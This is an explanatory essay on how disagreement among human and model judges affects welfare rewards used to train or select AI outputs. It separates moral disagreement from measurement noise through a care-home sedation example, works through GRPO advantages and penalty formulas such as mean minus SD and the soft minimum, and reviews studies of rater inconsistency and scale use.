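# Value disagreement and estimation noise in uncertainty-aware welfare rewards

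## Welfare rewards and what disagreement between judges can mean

A welfare reward is a score that estimates how good an outcome is for those it affects. AI developers can use it to train a model or to pick the best of several answers from a model. The score comes from judges: people, language models, or reward models, which learn from human ratings to predict how people would rate something new. Judges rarely agree exactly, and researchers measure the spread of their scores for one option by variance, standard deviation (SD) or range. Many designs treat disagreement as a sign of error and lower or withhold the reward when the spread is wide. Disagreement does sometimes come from error, but judges also disagree because they hold different moral views about what welfare is, whose welfare counts, or how to weigh one person's welfare against another's, in which case there may be no mistake.

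*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented an early learned welfare score. For the utilitarianism task of its ETHICS dataset, online workers ranked about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios by how pleasant each would be for the person in it, and language models learned to score the scenarios in a way that reproduced the rankings. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the team discarded sets with substantial disagreement, so the models never received the most contested cases.

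Newer proposals take up questions on which people disagree. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize companies for training chatbots mostly on what raters like in the moment. They want at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term well-being, with rewards for outcomes such as reduced regret and sustained progress toward goals. One of the hard choices they leave open is whose interests the objective should represent. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) describes a test, not yet used for training, in which several language models act as expert judges and score answers on seven dimensions of a flourishing life.

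### How scores steer a model

For example, a care home might ask an AI system to draft care plans for a very ill resident who can no longer speak for herself. Her current care includes a low dose of a sedative. The system drafts three plans, and five judges score each from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: present care | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
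| B: heavy sedation | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| C: no sedation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

The simplest use of these numbers is best-of-n selection, in which the system produces n answers, computes a reward for each, and returns the answer with the highest reward. If the reward is the plain mean, the system returns plan B for the care home.

Training makes the same comparison but changes the model itself. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, each answer i gets a reward r_i, and the training program turns the reward into an "advantage":

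A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / SD(r)

The update then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. With the three plans as the group, the average reward is 5.53 and the SD is 0.62, so the advantages are −0.86 for A, +1.40 for B and −0.54 for C. The model learns to propose heavy sedation and avoid both alternatives. Real groups are larger. DeepSeekMath uses 64 answers, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), where language-model judges supply the GRPO rewards on open-ended tasks, uses eight. In *MoralReason* (2025), GRPO also moved a model's answers to moral dilemmas toward utilitarianism or duty-based ethics, depending on the reward, but had little success with virtue ethics.

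In both uses, only the differences within one prompt matter, so adding two points to every plan would change nothing. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge's overall correlation with reference scores can overstate how well it chooses between answers. Across 5,000 prompts, a language-model judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of that came from telling easy prompts from hard ones. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and picking the answer the judge scored highest out of four captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Plans A and C are 0.2 points apart on a ten-point scale, so a small change in how the panel's scores are combined can reverse their order.

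### What a judge reports

The instruction to score a plan from 0 to 10 doesn't specify what the score measures. A judge might report her own welfare, estimate somebody else's, or give a moral verdict on the whole plan, and the row 8, 8, 8, 8, 0 means something different in each case.

Suppose the five judges are residents who have all lived under heavy sedation, and each reports their own experience. Four did well and one did terribly, but they don't disagree, because all five reports can be right. The spread measures inequality, and more careful questioning would not shrink it. The remaining question is how much one person's misery should count against the comfort of four.

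Now suppose the five are nurses and relatives estimating the welfare of one resident. If they mean the same thing by welfare, some of them must be wrong. Such disagreement is familiar to dementia researchers. On the QoL-AD, a quality-of-life scale for dementia, *Quality of Life Assessments in Individuals With Young-Onset Dementia and Their Caregivers* reports a mean of 35.7 from patients about themselves and 29.0 from caregivers about the patients. Part of such a gap may depend on the question. In *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024) distinguish between asking a proxy to answer as the patient would and asking for the proxy's own view of the patient's quality of life. In the pooled results that *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* cites, proxies who tried to answer as the patient would differed from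 the patients' own reports by about 0.25 SD, and proxies who gave their own view differed by about 0.53 SD. Judges who interpret the question differently without saying so will therefore give different estimates even if they have all noticed the same things about the resident.

A moral verdict depends on more than the resident's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes what is good for a person from what is morally good. Giving to charity, for example, may be morally good whether or not it was good for the giver. A judge can likewise think heavy sedation would be best for the resident and still score it 0 because she never agreed to it. Verdicts often have to balance several people too. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal reward for a group as a weighted sum, R = Σ w_i u_i, where u_i is how well person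 i fares and w_i is how much that person counts. A judge who gives one overall number has to estimate every u_i and choose every w_i, and nobody can tell from a low score whether it reflects the welfare estimates or the weights.

People who rate chatbot answers on contested subjects mostly give verdicts of this kind. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries what a good answer to each prompt should do, and found them trading values off against each other. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the answer should include the relevant Islamic context, and another was that it should leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it.

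Even the narrower question of how well the resident fares depends on a moral view, because philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists think it consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think people fare well to the extent that they get what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person besides pleasure and satisfied desire. By the hedonist's measure, a heavily sedated resident who feels calm is doing well. A desire theorist needs to know whether she wanted to stay awake. Someone whose list includes autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as a candidate, will count its loss against plan B however calm she is.

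### Two stories behind one table

In the terror story, the fifth judge has evidence that the sedative leaves patients motionless, terrified and unable to report it. She cares about the same things as the other four judges. She scores the heavy dose at 0, the light dose at 5 and giving no dose at 10.

Assume that good evidence would persuade the other four to adopt her scores, and that she would adopt theirs if the evidence proved unsound. Let p be the probability that she is right about the drug. The expected score is then 8(1 − p) for plan B and 4 + 6p for plan C, while plan A stays at 5. B is best when p is below 2/7, or about 29%, and C is best when p is above that, so A is never best.

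The panel's means of 6.4 and 5.2 are exactly what these formulas give for p = 1/5. Averaging therefore treats the share of judges who believe the evidence as the probability that the evidence is sound. It would be more sensible to examine the evidence itself, such as whether patients who came off the drug remember being afraid, and whether their heart rate climbs while their faces stay still. Good answers would move p toward 0 or 1, which would narrow the spread between judges.

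In the lucidity story, all five judges agree that the drug brings calm without fear and leaves the woman hardly a waking hour. Four of them care most about comfort. The fifth thinks that for this woman, being awake, recognizing her daughter and being able to refuse a spoonful of soup matter more than comfort, and gives the same scores of 0, 5 and 10 as before.

The algebra is the same, except that p is replaced by w, the weight given to the fifth judge's view. Plan C again overtakes plan B at 2/7. But someone has to choose w, and readings from heart-rate monitors are irrelevant to that choice. If each judge gets one vote, w is 1/5 and B wins. If the two moral views get equal weight, w is 1/2 and C wins by 7 points to 4. Both results assume that a 10 from one judge means as much as a 10 from another. Facts about what the resident used to want might help in choosing w, but only for people who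 already think her wishes should settle the matter.

The terror story requires evidence and the lucidity story requires a moral decision, but the fifteen scores are the same in both. Any rule that uses only those scores must therefore give the same result for both stories. That includes rules that reduce the reward wherever annotators' scores vary, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026).

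### Facts, values and noise

Factual uncertainty means not knowing what an action will do to the people it affects, and it produces the whole spread in the terror story. Value disagreement is the part of the spread that comes from judges' different moral views, and it remains even when they agree on the facts and use the scale the same way. Estimation noise is broader than factual uncertainty because it covers everything in the spread that better measurement or more evidence would remove, including random error.

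Random error can be large, and it can look like a change of moral view. Zheng and colleagues had language models score travel plans for groups of two to eight people, then score them again after rewording that left the plans unchanged. For decent plans with eight travellers, rewording produced 2.6 times as much score variance as repetition without rewording. When one of the models also had to state how much weight it gave each traveller, the weights changed with the wording. This change is noise, because nobody believes a traveller matters more when the text mentions her first. Such noise still harms training. If it has the same variance as the true gaps between eight answers, then by Zheng and colleagues' formula GRPO pushes in the wrong direction for about one in seven of the answers that lie one standard deviation from the group's average.

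The idea that disagreement is not only error has a long history among people who collect human labels. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity, differences of interpretation and plural values among its sources. But a choice or a score does not reveal its cause. *Value uncertainty*, an essay on what people value, gives the example of a man who keeps smoking. He may prefer cigarettes to extra years of life, or he may not know how smoking harms him.

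Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, offer some evidence that disagreement like that in the lucidity story is common, at least among language models. They asked 21 models to compare pairs of chatbot answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and correctness. With two models that favoured answers by position excluded, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. On one pair of home-workout answers, the 19 remaining judges found the same differences but weighed them differently. They split 8 to 11 on the winner, yet all 19 rated one answer more specific, and all 18 whose verdict on insight stayed the same when the order was swapped rated the other more insightful.

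However, agreement was weaker than the average suggests when judges picked different winners. In those cases, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so these disputes look more like the terror story. Preferring insight to specificity is also hardly a moral position. The study supports the claim that people and models can share perceptions but differ in priorities, but it doesn't show how often that happens with welfare.

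### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds, which do not correspond to facts and values. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing itself, like the next roll of a die, and more data does not remove it.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty does not line up with the distinction between facts and values. Whether the sedative causes terror is a factual question, and the uncertainty about it is epistemic. Whether this particular resident will have a bad reaction that no test can predict is also a factual question, but the uncertainty is aleatoric. Moral disagreement can also fall into either category. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) classifies variation in human preferences as aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement within an ensemble, a set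 of separately trained reward models, as epistemic. Under that scheme, the same dispute about lucidity would count as aleatoric if one model learned from all five judges and as epistemic if five models each learned from one of them. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, finds that even without moral questions, the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty changes with the definition and the class of models one considers.

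Some designs also assume that a single true reward exists. *RewardUQ* (2026), for example, puts upper and lower confidence bounds around "the true underlying reward". The assumption holds in the terror story, because the drug either terrifies people or it doesn't. Whether it holds in the lucidity story is part of what moral philosophers argue about.

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that enough data would explain away, but this definition has a flaw that matters for the care home. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden coin decides what happens under one condition, while all the data come from another condition where the coin has no effect. More of that data would never reveal how the coin landed, but a single observation under the first condition would. The same applies to the terror story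 if patients' faces look calm whether or not they are afraid. The judges would learn nothing from a thousand more hours at the bedside, but they might learn a lot from a few reports by patients who woke and remembered. This kind of spread still counts as estimation noise because obtainable evidence would remove it, but that evidence has to be of a different kind from what the judges already have.

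Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can fall to zero while the uncertainty it was supposed to measure does not change, because models with the same training come to give the same answer. Human judges can also overlook the same thing. All five judges gave plan A a 5, and in the terror story four of them had never considered what the light dose might be doing to her.

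## Why judges give different welfare scores

In each of the two care-home stories, the fifth judge disagreed for a single reason. Judges on a real panel usually disagree for several reasons at once. A judge's scores may vary at random. She may use the scale differently from her colleagues, expect a plan to have different effects, or interpret the question differently. She may have no settled opinion and write a number only to fill in the form. Judges may also hold different theories of welfare, or disagree about whose welfare counts and how much. These moral differences are value disagreement. The other causes are estimation noise, although that label fits a missing opinion badly because there is no true opinion to estimate.

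### Random variation

A nurse may give heavy sedation an 8 before her shift and a 6 after it, without having changed her mind. The remedy is to ask her several times and take the average. Suppose each judge's scores vary around her steady view with variance σ², and the steady views vary across the panel with variance τ². If every judge scores the plan k times and reports her average, the expected variance across the panel is

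τ² + σ²/k

If stable differences between judges have variance τ² = 1 and the random error in each score has variance σ² = 4, the variance of the judges' average scores is 5 when each judge scores once, 2 when each scores four times, and 1.25 when each scores sixteen times. With one score each, the judges would appear to disagree strongly, but four-fifths of the variance would be random error. Repeated scoring reduces this error only if the repeats are independent. If a nurse remembers her first score and writes it down again, the error stays the same. τ² can include mistakes that a judge makes every time, as well as moral disagreement.

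### Use of the scale

Two judges can agree completely about a resident and still give different scores, because one of them never gives more than an 8. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured such habits with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. About 3,350 online workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate the darkness of circles and the lives of people in short descriptions, and to answer questions about their own lives.

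Apart from random error, each person's calibration answers were close to a straight-line function of everyone else's:

r = a + b·s

Here s is the average respondent's answer, a (the "shifter") moves all of one person's answers up or down, and b (the "stretcher") sets how much of the scale that person uses. When Benjamin and colleagues removed random error and differences in scale use, the variance in reported well-being fell by more than half. They also tested the correction on quantities with physical units, and it brought people's slider ratings of their own height closer to their height in ordinary units.

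Asking the same judge again does not remove these habits. About half of the variance in the shifter and nearly 90% of that in the stretcher persisted when people answered again, typically seven weeks later.

A shifter does little harm if every judge scores every plan, because it raises or lowers all of a judge's scores equally and doesn't change the order of the plans. A stretcher does more harm. Suppose three judges agree about every plan, but their scores move away from 5 at different rates, with b equal to 0.5, 1 and 1.5. All three give a 5 to a plan that deserves a 5, but they give 6.5, 8 and 9.5 to a plan that deserves an 8. Those scores have an SD of 1.2, so the better plan looks controversial even though the judges agree about it. In the survey, the point of agreement was higher on the scale. Many demographic groups gave similar answers to calibration questions with an average near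 70, but diverged on those with an average near 55.

The simplest correction is to standardize each person's answers by subtracting her own mean and dividing by her own SD. Benjamin and colleagues object that this removes real differences along with differences in scale use. In the care-home panel, standardizing reverses the order of two plans. Plan C (no sedation) beats plan A (present care) by 5.2 to 5 in the raw scores, but after standardization A averages −0.31 and C averages −0.54. The scores that shrink the most are those of the fifth judge, who gave 0, 5 and 10. That is right if she uses the ends of the scale for everything, but wrong if she thinks the stakes are far higher than the others do. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people answer life-satisfaction questions using only a few focal values of the scale, and that education helps to predict who does so. The fifth judge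 may be one of these people, and her answers about the circles would help to show whether she is.

Calibrating with circles cannot correct a habit that appears only when people rate lives, and only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all kinds of question. The straight-line formula is also an approximation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) reports experiments in which people's use of the scale departed only mildly from equal steps, and re-estimates more than 40,000 coefficients from over 80 economics papers on well-being. Allowing for these departures almost never changed the direction of an effect, but the relative sizes of effects were unreliable. By the same reasoning, a panel's scores are better evidence that pain is bad for the resident than of how many lucid hours would make up for an hour of pain.

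### Beliefs about outcomes

The terror story depended on a belief about a drug, but judges can also disagree about more ordinary facts. Plan C works only if somebody can sit with the resident when she wakes at night. A judge who knows that one carer looks after thirty residents will score it low, while a judge who assumes the plan includes extra staff will score it high. They agree about what would be good for her, and checking the staff rota would bring their scores together.

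Judges often don't notice that they have made such an assumption. Benjamin and colleagues discuss this problem for written descriptions of other people's lives. Readers fill in whatever the description omits, and what they add may reflect their own situation. If a description says a widower has moved in with his son, one reader may imagine company at breakfast and another may imagine daily quarrels, so the two are scoring different lives.

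### Readings of the question

A judge asked "How well will she fare under this plan?" may think of the coming week or the rest of the resident's life, and may or may not count her daughter's distress, if her daughter's happiness is part of what the resident cares about. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2023) asked people what they had in mind when they answered common questions about happiness and life satisfaction. The areas of life people considered, the period they thought about and how far they included other people varied between questions and between social groups. People's interpretations also differed from what researchers had assumed. Small changes of wording moved people toward the intended reading, so this part of the spread is fairly easy to reduce.

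The format of the question can create disagreement too. Two relatives asked to choose between an afternoon in the garden and an afternoon of music may choose differently even though each thinks either would be lovely. *Hidden Consensus* let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three chatbot answers separately, with three participants judging each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the other accepted answers.

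That percentage is weaker evidence of shared views than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. On 21.5% of prompts, more than one answer was accepted by all three participants, compared with about 18% expected under random acceptance. Still, participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time, so a forced choice would often have recorded a single winner when the participant found several answers acceptable. Their written reasons also suggest that at least some discarded answers had thoughtful support.

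### No settled opinion

A neighbour who has never thought about end-of-life care can still score the three plans, but her scores may not reflect any opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that such scores are common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

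Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types:

- A non-attitude is a rating with no preference behind it.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever she happens to notice.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from careless reading.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, and she would usually give it again.

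The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. By that rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure may overstate the inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same prompt and the same answer. In the others, the rater may have been responding to a real difference.

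For a stricter test, the team kept only the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive the other.

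These proportions are weak evidence of how many ratings overall are genuine, because the 44 cases include only people who contradicted themselves. The labels also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were labelled non-attitudes, while none of the four value-laden cases were. A welfare panel rarely scores greetings, so its unstable judgments would more often resemble those about Kanye West, where the rater has real considerations in mind but hasn't decided how to weigh them.

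Wording can determine which considerations people notice. PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rephrased version.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if their choices were switched. Fifty online participants chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. Four times for each participant, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

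People who missed a swap may still have had a preference. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, and participants may have trusted the page over their own memory. Some wrote explanations that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. Moral opinions also seem firmer than opinions about unfamiliar chatbot text. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed between 33% and 50% of swaps involving their moral attitudes.

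Judges' unstable answers can damage a reward without being noticed. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels used to train two reward models, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping about one in six labels for that model, or one in three for the larger one, halved the difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers.

### Removing inconsistent judges

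Dropping judges who contradict themselves is an obvious response, but it can change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. According to their appendix, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of annotators, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. If the halves rated the same number of prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the mean by about 6.6 points.

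The appendix also describes a simulation that drew five annotators at a time. Drawing only from the consistent half reversed 17 of the full panel's verdicts, compared with 11 for the inconsistent half, so the consistent half was less typical of the panel.

Could such a filter remove people whose views are sincere but unusual? It could, because the filter did not use repeated ratings. Language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes of harm, such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, the team then calculated

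inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings

The measure is based on the assumption that a person with settled views should rate prompts on the same theme alike. Suppose one theme contains five requests for advice on sedating patients. One judge objects to all sedation and rates every request 90, so the variance is zero. Another thinks sedation is fine if the patient agreed to it and terrible otherwise. She gives 10 to the three requests that mention consent and 90 to the two that don't, so the variance is 1,536. If her ratings on other themes are a similar mixture, her inconsistency is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a weak or absent preference. But she has a clear principle and would give the same ratings tomorrow. The filter might still drop her, though it would keep the judge who objects to all sedation.

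So this filter won't exclude an unusual view that condemns or approves a whole theme, but it may exclude one that draws distinctions the themes ignore. The paper's separate test of similar prompts has a related weakness. A researcher decided in advance which prompt in each pair was more harmful, and expected a question about self-injury to be less harmful if the person said they wanted to avoid the risks. A judge who thinks such reassurances are often a pretext could sincerely rank the two prompts the other way. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that apparent reversals may come from "idiosyncratic value systems".

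Demographic traits, political views and the importance of religion explained very little of who was inconsistent, so the filter probably would not remove a whole demographic, political or religious group. However, the analysis covered 97 people and did not directly measure their moral principles. Whether filtering improves reward models is an open question.

Repeating identical items would be a fairer test, because the judge who cares about consent would pass it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats, and estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A repeat test would not catch a judge who misreads the question the same way each time. It would also fail a thoughtful judge who is torn between comfort and lucidity, whose uncertainty may be worth knowing about.

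### How much everyday disagreement is moral

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined why people disagree about ordinary chatbot answers, using two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Excluding cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, people preferred opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

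The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. One disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
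| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and faulty output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement is not simple error. More than 75% of cases of disagreement involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Sorting the cases took some judgment, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled 50 new examples from each dataset (kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

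Very little of this disagreement is moral. Moral views could enter through the refusal categories, for example when people disagree about whether a chatbot should describe "acceptable" ways to hit a pet. Safety and different kinds of refusal account for a fair share of the disagreements in MultiPref but none in the HelpSteer2 sample. Liking short answers is a matter of taste, not a mistake or a moral view. In a welfare reward, it might even reflect a fact about the user, since a brief answer may suit one person and confuse another.

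The causes of disagreement depend on the questions, and people mostly ask chatbots for things like recipes and help with code, so disagreements over chatbot answers don't show that welfare judges rarely disagree morally. But a reward model can hide disagreement among welfare judges too, whatever its cause. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged HelpSteer2 scores, the average gap between its scores for the preferred answer and the other was 1.57 points where people agreed, and still 1.34 points where each answer had people who strongly preferred it.

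### Theories of welfare

Judges who agree on the facts of a case can still score it differently because they disagree about what welfare is. Suppose a woman with dementia asks every evening when her husband, who died years ago, will be home. If the staff tell her the truth, she will grieve as if for the first time. If they say he is on his way, she will settle down and forget. A hedonist will score the lie well because it spares her pain. A desire theorist may point out that she wants her husband to come home, which the lie does not achieve. Someone who counts knowledge of one's own life as part of welfare will subtract something for the deception.

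About 970 philosophers answered a question on well-being in an international online survey in late 2020. Of these, 53% accepted or leaned toward objective-list theories, 19% desire theories and 13% hedonism, while 20% gave some other answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Half chose only the objective list, 15% only desire satisfaction and 10% only hedonism, so two respondents drawn at random would have chosen the same single theory about 28% of the time.

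The figures do not predict how a panel would score. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and most worked in the English-speaking analytic tradition. People with different theories also agree about many cases, since severe pain is bad for someone on almost any view. And people who all accept an objective-list theory may have different lists.

The theories conflict directly on another survey question, which asked whether respondents would enter an "experience machine", an imaginary device that replaces real life with pleasant experiences. About 77% said no and 13% said yes. Factual uncertainty explains little of this split because the thought experiment stipulates what the machine does, although some people may doubt that it would work.

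Philosophers' positions also appear steadier than ratings of chatbot answers. Among people who took both this survey and an earlier one in 2009, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points. These are net changes, so they would not show equal numbers of people switching in opposite directions. The comparison also excludes the question on well-being, which was new in 2020.

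### Whose welfare counts, and how much

Suppose the care home wants to replace beef with farmed fish on its menu, and three judges score the change. The first thinks fish feel nothing and gives the change an 8. The second thinks fish can suffer but that a care home should consider only its residents, and also gives it an 8. The third thinks fish can suffer and that their suffering counts, and gives it a 2. The third judge disagrees with the first about a fact and with the second about morality.

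Philosophers disagree about both animal consciousness and the ethics of eating animals. In the 2020 survey, 65% thought that at least some fish are conscious, and 15% rejected the idea. In the same survey, 48% thought it was permissible in ordinary circumstances to eat both meat and other animal products, 26% only the other products, and 18% neither.

Judges who agree about whose welfare counts and accept the same welfare estimates may still weigh that welfare differently. For example, one staffing plan might leave two residents with welfare levels of 1 and 9, and another might leave them with 4 and 5. A judge who adds the levels prefers the first plan, by 10 to 9. A judge who gives more weight to people who are badly off might add the square roots instead and prefer the second plan, by about 4.24 to 4.

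Some people also reject the idea that an overall score should depend only on how people fare. In the survey, 63% of philosophers favoured diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, and 13% opposed it. When the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge, 22% favoured pushing him and 56% opposed it. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so many respondents must care about how the one person comes to die.

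## Rewards that subtract a penalty for disagreement

If the care home's system uses the average score, it recommends heavy sedation, even though one judge in five gave that plan a 0. To give such a low score more weight, a designer can subtract a disagreement penalty from the average, which grows with the spread between the judges' scores. Like any rule that uses only the scores, this one cannot distinguish the terror story from the lucidity story.

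### The formulas applied to the care plans

Four rules are common. In the formulas, r_1 to r_n are the judges' scores for one plan, and the designer chooses λ or β to set how harsh the penalty is.

- Mean minus SD: mean(r) − λ × SD(r)
- Mean minus variance: mean(r) − λ × SD(r)²
- Minimum: the lowest of r_1 to r_n
- Soft minimum, or entropic value: −(1/β) × log of the average of exp(−β × r_i)

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the three plans score as follows.

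| Rule | A: present care | B: heavy sedation | C: no sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 5 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Mean minus SD | 5 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Mean minus variance | 5 | −3.8 | −0.6 |
| Minimum | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Soft minimum | 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

All four penalties move plan A from last place to first. Much milder settings would be enough, since A overtakes both other plans once λ passes 0.44 under mean minus SD, or β passes about 0.21 under the soft minimum. When mean minus SD is the training reward, the GRPO advantages are +1.39 for A, −0.49 for B and −0.91 for C, so the model learns to leave the resident's care as it is instead of proposing heavy sedation.

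Mean minus SD is a simple lower-bound reward. If the scores are noisy readings of one true value, that value may well be below their average, and subtracting some multiple of the SD gives a cautious estimate of it. Subtracting the variance follows the same idea but penalizes wide spreads much more than narrow ones. Its effect also depends on the scoring scale. If the judges scored from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the means would shrink tenfold and the variances a hundredfold, and plan B would win by 0.54 to 0.50 with λ still at 1.

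The argument for the minimum is different. The lowest score cannot exceed a plan's true value unless every judge overestimates the plan. But a single mistake can decide the outcome, and larger panels make more mistakes. If each judge independently has a 1% chance of entering a 0 by accident, the chance that at least one judge does so for a given plan is about 5% on a panel of five and over 99% on a panel of 500.

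The soft minimum lies between the mean and the lowest score, approaching the mean as β approaches zero and the lowest score as β grows. For plan B at β = 0.5, each 8 contributes exp(−4), or about 0.018, to the average inside the logarithm, while the single 0 contributes 1, so the low score largely determines the result. One accidental 0 among 500 judges would lower plan A only from 5 to 4.96. In economics, the same formula gives the value that a certain kind of risk-averse gambler puts on a lottery. Here, the lottery would give the resident one of the five scores at random. This roughly fits the terror story, but in the lucidity story everybody knows what the dose will do, so there is no lottery.

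For small spreads, the soft minimum is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. The care-home spreads are too large for this approximation, which would give both B and C 3.8 after rounding, with B slightly ahead. The exact formula gives C 4.4 and B 3.1. The approximation misses this gap because variance doesn't depend on whether the outlying score is high or low.

This property causes a worse problem when the penalty is the SD. Mean minus SD gives plan C a reward of 2.8, although no judge scored it below 4. The reward is this low because the fifth judge gave the plan a 10. Each point she adds above 4 raises the mean by 0.2 and the SD by 0.4, which lowers the reward by 0.2. If she cut her score from 10 to 4, the reward would rise to 4. Mean minus variance can also fall when a judge raises her score, but the minimum and the soft minimum never do.

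### Two reasons to penalize spread

A designer may subtract a penalty for disagreement because she is unsure what the average is or because she objects to the disagreement itself, and these two reasons call for different formulas.

Suppose she regards the five judges as a random sample of the people who could have judged the plans, and wants to know what all of those people would say on average. The usual measure of her uncertainty is the standard error, SD/√n, which shrinks as the number of judges n grows. If larger panels give the same scores in the same proportions, so that four-fifths of the judges still give plan B an 8, the mean minus one standard error is:

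| Judges | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.97 | 4.13 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 5.95 | 4.86 |
| 500 | 5.00 | 6.26 | 5.09 |

With five judges, plan A scores slightly higher than plans B and C. With 500, plan B scores about 6.3 and plan C about 5.1, so both beat A, as they did under the plain mean. The designer was cautious because she had heard from only a few people, and that reason no longer applies with 500.

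A designer who objects to spread itself would keep subtracting the full SD, so Plans B and C would still score 3.2 and 2.8 with 500 judges or more. She might think that a plan should be tolerable to everyone, or that one terrible result in five is too many however good the other four are. Those are moral positions, so adding judges could neither confirm nor refute them.

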